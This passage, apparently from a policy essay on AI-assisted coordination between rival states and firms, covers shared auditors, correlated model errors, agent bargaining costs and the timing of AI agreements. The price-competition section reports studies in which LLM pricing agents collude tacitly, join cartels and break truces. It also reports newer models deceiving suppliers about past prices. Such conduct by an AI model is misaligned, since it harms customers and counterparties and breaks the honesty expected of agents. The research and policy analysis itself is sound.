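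Export controls make these options harder. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. If a shared auditor needed those chips, China might have to rent them in a country that could end its access. Joint engineering might need licences too, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export. The two governments could exempt a shared auditor, or design it to run on older chips that the controls don't cover.

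### Tools that fail together

Even an honestly built model has blind spots. If a popular model handles disputes over religious sites badly, the AI mediators built on it will probably have the same flaw.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this problem can arise even when everyone chooses sensibly. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule may look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Suppose that the best auditor catches 90% of breaches and the runner-up 85%, and that their misses are independent. Countries A and C are both watching B, and a warning from either is enough. If both use the best auditor, together they catch 90% of breaches. If C uses the runner-up instead, C's own tool is worse, but together they catch 98.5%.

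Countries that rely on the same AI auditor also get the same false accusations. For many tasks, several equally accurate models classify the same person differently. If somebody uses a second auditor, it might therefore clear a country that the most popular one wrongly flags.

Buying from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors always rose and fell together. This may be because the companies train on much of the same internet text, use human feedback in similar ways and build on similar designs. If two auditors each missed 10% of breaches and their misses had a correlation of 0.8, using both would reduce the share of breaches missed only from 10% to 8.2%, compared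 with 1% if their misses were independent.

That correlation probably overstates the problem. GPT-4o is an old model, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The study also measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always make the same error, even if they share no flaw.

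*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, which may need to account for how hard the questions are. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions. But if both always get the easier half right and each has a 60% chance of being right on the rest, they would agree on 76%, even if their errors on the harder half were independent.

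An auditor has less reason to care why two models fail on the same cases, because a cheater will seek out hard cases and can practise against any model on the market until a trick works.

Running several models in parallel is still useful, because people can investigate when their outputs differ. But every extra model adds costs, false alarms and another supplier that might leak secrets. One could be an older model, whose faults people have had years to learn and which is probably less capable of pursuing hidden aims. However, attackers will have learned those faults too, and a much more capable agent may be able to mislead an older mediator.

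### Who can afford the better agent?

In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices for its users. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could be cheap because software costs almost nothing to copy, but that an agent's price could rise with the stakes if it performs better with more computing power. Krier expects costs to keep falling, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. The comparison is weak because a bargaining agent, unlike a phone, may work less well when the other person has a better one.

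Suppose two sides, A and B, divide a gain of £100 in proportion to what each spends on computing. If each spends £1, each is left with £49. But if B spends £1, A does best to spend £9, which wins £90 and leaves £81. Both sides lose their reason to change what they spend only when each is spending £25, which leaves each with £25. Half the gain has then gone on computing, so bargaining can still be expensive even if the agents are cheap.

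AI agents could also narrow some gaps in experience. Someone who buys a house once a decade deals with professionals who handle sales every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could make up the difference by drawing on experience from millions of transactions.

For people who can't pay, Krier proposes that governments or philanthropists provide basic agents, much as courts provide public defenders. People might receive vouchers, like those Sweden uses for schools, or computing credits to spend as they choose. He would make the vouchers more generous for health care and democratic decisions than for parking disputes. In the £100 example, if one person had a public agent with £5 of computing, the other side would do best to spend about £17. The first person would then get about £22 of the £100, which is far better than nothing but well short of half. A government-supplied agent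 would also have a conflict of interest in any dispute between its user and that government.

A legal right to bring one's own agent would give people an alternative to agents that a government or platform controls. But it would most help people who already have good agents, and a platform could obey the law while giving outside agents slower access and less data. A small country negotiating with a great power has a similar disadvantage, and there is no higher government to provide it with vouchers for a good agent.

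### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Sellers in the same market also face a social dilemma. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers. Each earns 0.08 per round if all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 if all charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and each of the others earns only 0.08. When all charge 2.05, the sellers do best as a group, but their customers are worse off. Repeated interaction, which helped models cooperate in CoopEval, can also help sellers keep prices high.

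In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not message each other and were told to pursue long-run profit, with no suggestion that they collude. Prices still settled above the competitive level. Profits came close to monopoly levels when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability. Mentioning the extra sales from lower prices led the agents to set lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

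The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This made the agent set higher prices, so concern about price wars was partly why prices were high. The main finding also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes such collusion break down. Most of the agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and "short-sighted" agents had instructions to maximise short-term profit.

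| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, differences in information, and having four or more sellers all weakened collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not weaken it, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. An older, weaker model may therefore fail to keep a stronger one in check.

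Lee tested whether sellers still collude when they use models from different companies, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini agents 72%, and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models made no significant difference on average, although a market with one model from each company was less collusive than the average single-model market.

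In the mixed markets, the DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to set the high price, and its rivals then profited by charging slightly less. If a regulator punished only the seller that raised the price, it could miss the one that gained the most.

These markets are much simpler than real ones. But Lee also cites a study of German petrol stations that used older pricing software. In places with two competitors, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Collusion is generally illegal only if the sellers have agreed to it, so competition law may not cover programs that keep prices high without communicating.

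Auditing is one proposed remedy, but checking the model and its instructions would not be enough. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices also depend on how a company deploys its agent. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. An auditor would therefore also need to know what data an agent receives and how often it acts. Publishing those details might make it easier for rivals to predict one another and keep prices high.

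Newer models may be less likely to collude openly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. The later Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either.

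All three newer models still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower amounts. A government couldn't assume that an agent trained to refuse cartels would also be honest in a negotiation.

An agent may also know the rules and still break them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar coordination. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. When someone asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. But even an agent that refuses to join a cartel may keep prices high without any explicit agreement, as the agents did in the experiment by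 Fish and colleagues.

### Agreement among whom?

Whether more coordination is good or bad depends on who takes part and who is harmed. In the earlier example based on Krier's delivery truck, fumes did £5 of harm to a street and a detour cost £3, so the truck took the detour. If that harm is split equally among ten households and only five have agents, the truck's agent can offer those five slightly more than £2.50 in total, and the truck drives through. Everyone in the deal gains, but the other five households breathe the fumes without compensation, and the street as a whole suffers £5 of harm to save the company a £3 detour.

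Krier also imagines the AI agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to demand compensation from a polluting factory. Rival manufacturers could use the same technology to agree on prices. Many countries already treat coordination differently depending on who is coordinating and against whom. They let workers bargain as a group but forbid competing firms to fix prices.

Secrecy makes these distinctions harder to enforce. A colonel planning a coup has to recruit other officers, any of whom may report him. If he needs five and each has a 20% chance of reporting him, he has only about a 33% chance of approaching all five safely. A confidential matching tool could remove that risk by revealing the names only once six officers had signed up. Citizens who want to resist a dictator could use the tool in the same way. To help one group and refuse the other, the operator would need to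 know what its users were planning, which would break confidentiality.

AI agents might also reach agreements that neglect the interests of the people they represent. If two governments used AI delegates built on the same model, the delegates could settle on terms that favour the company that trained them, or that oblige both governments to keep using its mediator. Some models favour models from their own family, which makes this more plausible. People could insist on approving the terms, but they might miss a harmful clause if the agreement were too long or complicated to check.

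The easiest exclusion to foresee is one that benefits the agents' owners. If rival AI companies agree to slow down, they limit what they sell, much as a cartel does. Customers might pay more, and smaller developers might have to follow rules that the leading companies wrote for themselves. The public could still gain if the agreement averted a serious danger. A government could hear from customers and smaller developers before approving such a deal, but any group it allowed to block the deal could hold out for better terms.

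## Should governments and companies act now, wait, or do both?

Nobody knows yet whether trustworthy tools will arrive in time, or whether rivals would accept the people who run them. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to seek an agreement now, wait for better tools, or try now and try again later. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mostly in work on land, pollution and investment.

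### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) brought the idea into the study of natural resources in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) gives the example of a landowner who can develop a tract now or later, but cannot undo the development. If the owner will soon learn whether the land is worth more developed or wild, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Fisher shows that the mathematics matches Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 theory of investment, in which a firm decides whether to build a factory before it knows what its product will sell for.

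To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose a limit on AI has an unrecoverable cost of 10 and is equally likely to prevent harm worth 30 or to prevent nothing. Imposing it now is worth 5 on average. If governments will know in a year whether the danger is real, they can wait and impose the limit only if it is. They then gain 20 half the time, or 10 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 5, the difference between the two averages.

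But harm may build up during that year, and some may be permanent. If the delay would lose more than 10 of the 30, governments do better to act now. Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, repeats a related caution that a later choice counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to make it and limited losses in the meantime. Governments have no guaranteed right to an AI agreement in 2028.

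Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of permanence that "work in opposite directions". Money spent on complying with a policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but environmental damage can also be permanent, which favours acting early. In his basic model, a government can permanently end one kind of pollution at a fixed cost, while the harm from that pollution changes unpredictably from year to year. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the damage it would prevent is worth as much as the policy costs. With uncertainty, it should wait until that damage is worth more than the cost. Under Pindyck's formula, the damage must be worth twice the cost if the interest rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year.

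This supports waiting before imposing a costly and permanent rule. It applies much less to a rule that governments can loosen, or to opening negotiations, which takes few resources. The damage in this model also builds up gradually, whereas an AI catastrophe might be sudden.

Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the permanence of policy costs often matters more than the permanence of environmental damage, but he re-examines that result for cases with an avoidable tipping point. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best climate policy if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favour early action. AI seems closer to the case for early action, because capabilities can double in months and researchers still struggle to design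 tests that show whether a model is dangerous.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Genus and Stirling quote his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on a book about global AI governance, applies the dilemma to when governments should act on AI.

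If AI tools make agreement between rivals easier later, AI is an exception to the dilemma, because it would become easier to control as it spreads. That could happen if inspection and negotiation tools improved faster than companies and armies came to depend on AI.

The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that rich democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe. People who want limits often lose the first dispute or two, then win as the harm grows and solutions get cheaper. For example, drivers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. But this pattern counts as success only if the environment can absorb the harm without suddenly collapsing in the meantime. The article also lists AI among technologies that are hard to control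 because one name covers many different activities, so a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones.

Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he preferred systems made of many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI depends on the kind of infrastructure he warned about, and companies that have spent billions on data centres will resist rules that would leave those centres idle. But large sites are easier to inspect than small ones, so a shift to smaller sites could make AI easier to correct but agreements about it harder to verify.

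### One attempt or two?

As a second invented example, suppose an agreement is worth 100. An attempt now has a 30% chance of success. A later attempt has a 60% chance if the tools arrive in time, but only 5% if they don't, because competition will have left rivals with too much to lose from restraint. If *t* is the chance that the tools arrive in time, waiting is worth 60*t* + 5(1 − *t*), or 5 + 55*t*. A single attempt now is worth 30, so waiting is better only if *t* exceeds about 45%.

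But rivals who fail now can usually try again. If *t* is 50%, waiting is worth 32.5. Trying now, and then again if that fails, is worth 30 + 0.7 × 32.5 = 52.75. The early attempt is worth making unless its downsides, including any harm to later chances, exceed about 20. Even if the tools were certain to arrive in time, an early attempt would add 12, because it might succeed and remove the need for a later one.

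A failed attempt could damage later chances. Leaders who have publicly rejected terms may be embarrassed to accept them later. Each side may accuse the other of negotiating in bad faith, and companies that fear limits may organise against them. If early success has a 30% chance, a failure would have to remove about 89% of the later chance for waiting to be the better plan. That much damage seems unlikely. The Soviet Union, for example, rejected a missile freeze in 1964 but signed an agreement on missiles in 1972.

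The result changes if early success is very unlikely. Alexander's AI forecasters gave a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI a chance of about 2% at most. At 2%, an early attempt adds only 1.35 percentage points to the overall chance of agreement, and that gain disappears if failure cuts the later chance by about 4% of its value. An ambitious proposal with almost no support can do more harm than good, while a narrower one with better odds may still be worth trying.

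An early attempt can also do harm if it succeeds. Suppose rivals can now get only a weak agreement worth 20, again with a 30% chance, and that signing it would end any interest in a stronger one. Trying for it now, and waiting if that fails, is worth 28.75, less than the 32.5 from waiting alone. But if the rivals could later replace the weak agreement with the full one, with the same chance of success as if they had waited, trying now would be worth 36.55. So whether a weak agreement is worth signing may depend on how easily the parties can strengthen it.

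### The case for waiting

Governments and companies may have few chances to slow AI development, and using them later may do more good. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a pause would matter most once AI can automate much of AI research. He said that having six months instead of two for safety work then could make an enormous difference, and that clear evidence of what AI can do would increase political support. He worried that an earlier pause, especially a voluntary one, could use up the chance for a later one. He saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to the dangerous period.

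If a month of restraint did five times as much good later as it does now, a month now would be worthwhile only if it shortened the later pause by less than six days. Restraint also makes people wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. If governments imposed a strict limit now and no danger appeared, opponents could call it pointless and make the next limit harder to pass.

Safety research may also improve as AI does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report the argument that researchers learn more from studying capable systems and can use those systems as assistants. If so, pausing too early would delay some of the research the pause was meant to allow.

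The case for waiting is stronger against a long and costly pause now than against preparing for one. Accepting some restraint now may not reduce people's willingness to accept more later, and inspectors, laws and experience from a small agreement could make a later pause easier. Waiting for the most useful moment also requires governments to recognise it and act within months. Shulman himself doubted whether AI advisers would be good enough, and trusted enough, when governments had to make the early decisions.

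### The case for acting

Governments can usually loosen a limit that turns out to be too strict, but they can't recall a model once it has been released for download, or easily find chips sold before anyone kept a register. If a rival gains a decisive lead, they may not get another chance to negotiate. These are reasons to act before the evidence is complete, as long as the action is easier to undo than the harm it prevents.

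A government's choice can also change what its rivals do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. They accept that a country might be right to race if its rival were certain to do so, but they find such certainty implausible. Waiting does nothing to reassure a rival, and rapid development in the meantime may convince it that a race has begun.

They also argue that AI poses catastrophic risks, including a takeover by AI, misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of control, and that these risks rest on different assumptions. A government that waits for proof of one danger may therefore overlook the rest. To illustrate with invented numbers, if five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

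A government can't reach an agreement by itself, which weakens the case for acting now. Urging leaders to act doesn't help if they have no terms that a rival would accept. The early steps that are easiest to defend, such as training inspectors or registering a country's own chips, would be useful even if the rival refused.

### Ways to do both

Several measures let governments act without committing themselves fully.

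| Measure | What it costs | What it preserves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow early agreement | Negotiators' time and a little freedom of action | Working relationships and rules to build on | Leaders treat it as the final deal |
| Review or expiry date | Less assurance as the date approaches | The chance to correct a bad rule | One party lets a good rule lapse |
| If-then commitment | Regular testing, and safeguards prepared in advance | Freedom to develop AI until a danger sign appears | Tests miss the sign, or someone moves the trigger |
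| Verification capacity before a treaty | Money, staff and some exposure of secrets | The ability to sign and check a deal quickly | Equipment becomes outdated before anyone uses it |
| Funding for coordination tools | Money and skilled people | A better chance of agreement later | The tools arrive late or serve only one side |

A narrow agreement is much like the trial projects in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. A firm that runs a small trial learns to use AI without committing to a full system, while a firm that only waits builds no skills. Two governments could similarly try inspections at one data centre each and learn which questions cause trouble before more depends on the answers.

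In the earlier example, suppose extra funding raised the chance of timely tools from 50% to 60%. That would add 5.5 to the value of waiting but only 3.85 to the value of trying twice, because rivals who reach a deal early don't need the tools. Now suppose governments trained inspectors and registered chips, which raised the chance of a later deal without the new tools from 5% to 15%. That would add 3.5 to the value of trying twice. Such preparation helps most if the tools are late, so it complements funding them well.

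### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a set action if a certain condition is met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI companies use these promises in their safety policies. For example, a developer might promise tighter security, limits on who can use a model and constant monitoring if tests show that the model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

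This approach suits rivals who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, because a party that expects no danger also expects to give up little by making the promise. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reports that Maas, whose book it reviews, doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques and would rather regulate capabilities. But that requires measuring capabilities early enough to act. If safeguards take six months to install and models need only four months to get from the trigger to the dangerous level, the trigger is at least two months too late. Companies also write their own safety policies, so a rival can't rely on the thresholds staying the same.

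Some promises depend on what other developers do. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

If every leading developer made this promise, each would still be waiting for proof that the others had stopped. Verification would let rivals act on these promises, which is a good reason to build it before a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the proposal is a genuine call to slow down. A company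 could answer him by paying for verification and letting outsiders test it at the company's own data centres.

### How should an agreement end?

Rivals may sign more readily if they know how they can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and NATO members to limit the computing power developers may use to train a model. The parties could raise the limit in stages as the danger falls, or end it.

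Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what would show that it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

| Treaty | How it could end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Any party could end it from the end of 1936 with two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended on the first possible date |
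| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A decision on extension after 25 years; members can leave over "extraordinary events" | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew in 2003; many members don't recognise this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | No end date; either side could leave over extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 to build missile defences |
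| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No end date; members can leave with three months' notice | Nobody has left, but Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted to past violations |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

The biological weapons case shows that a treaty can be failing even when no state has left it. A state that can cheat in secret has no need to withdraw openly, which would at least warn the other members.

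Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by how well they track the danger, how easily everyone can check them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties have used them. An expiry date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best but is harder to verify. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none found a way to do so in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

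Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safe development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke chose four months, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

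The plan lets governments start before they agree on what counts as safe. But an extension needs consent, so a party that wants to race can refuse every proposal until the agreement expires. A known end date may also weaken cooperation, as it did in Chupilkin's war games. Finke warns that developers could spend the final months preparing to expand. A safer default would keep the limit in force until most parties, including both leading powers, voted to change it. States would give up more freedom under that rule, so some might refuse to sign.

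A fixed limit on computing power also gets weaker as training methods improve. At the rate of improvement Scher and Thiergart cite, a developer that stayed within the limit for five years could reach results that would have taken about 300 times as much computing power at the start. The parties would therefore need the power to tighten the limit, as parties to the Montreal Protocol could, as well as relax it.

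A treaty can leave such numbers out of its main text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Finke uses as a model, calls its numerical thresholds guesses that need more study. It points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

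### Can promised tools become an excuse for delay?

A government that doesn't want limits, or a company that would lose money from limits, can justify waiting by saying that better tools are coming. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar worry about climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter warming. If people think climate engineering will be cheap, politicians may feel less pressure to cut emissions. The article presents this as a possible danger and offers no evidence that it has happened.

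In the invented example, a government that thinks it has only one attempt will wait if it believes the tools have more than a 45% chance of arriving in time. A company that wants delay can therefore get it by making the government somewhat more optimistic, without proving that the tools work. The delay can then repeat. If the tools always seem a year away, and each year of waiting leaves only an 80% chance that agreement is still possible, the chance falls to about 33% after five years.

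This is not a good reason to stop building the tools, but the promise of better ones is more credible with a budget, a deadline and a test that outsiders can run. Governments could also decide in advance what they will do if the tools miss the deadline. They might agree, for example, to start with chip registers and human inspectors if no confidential auditor has withstood paid attackers by the end of 2027.
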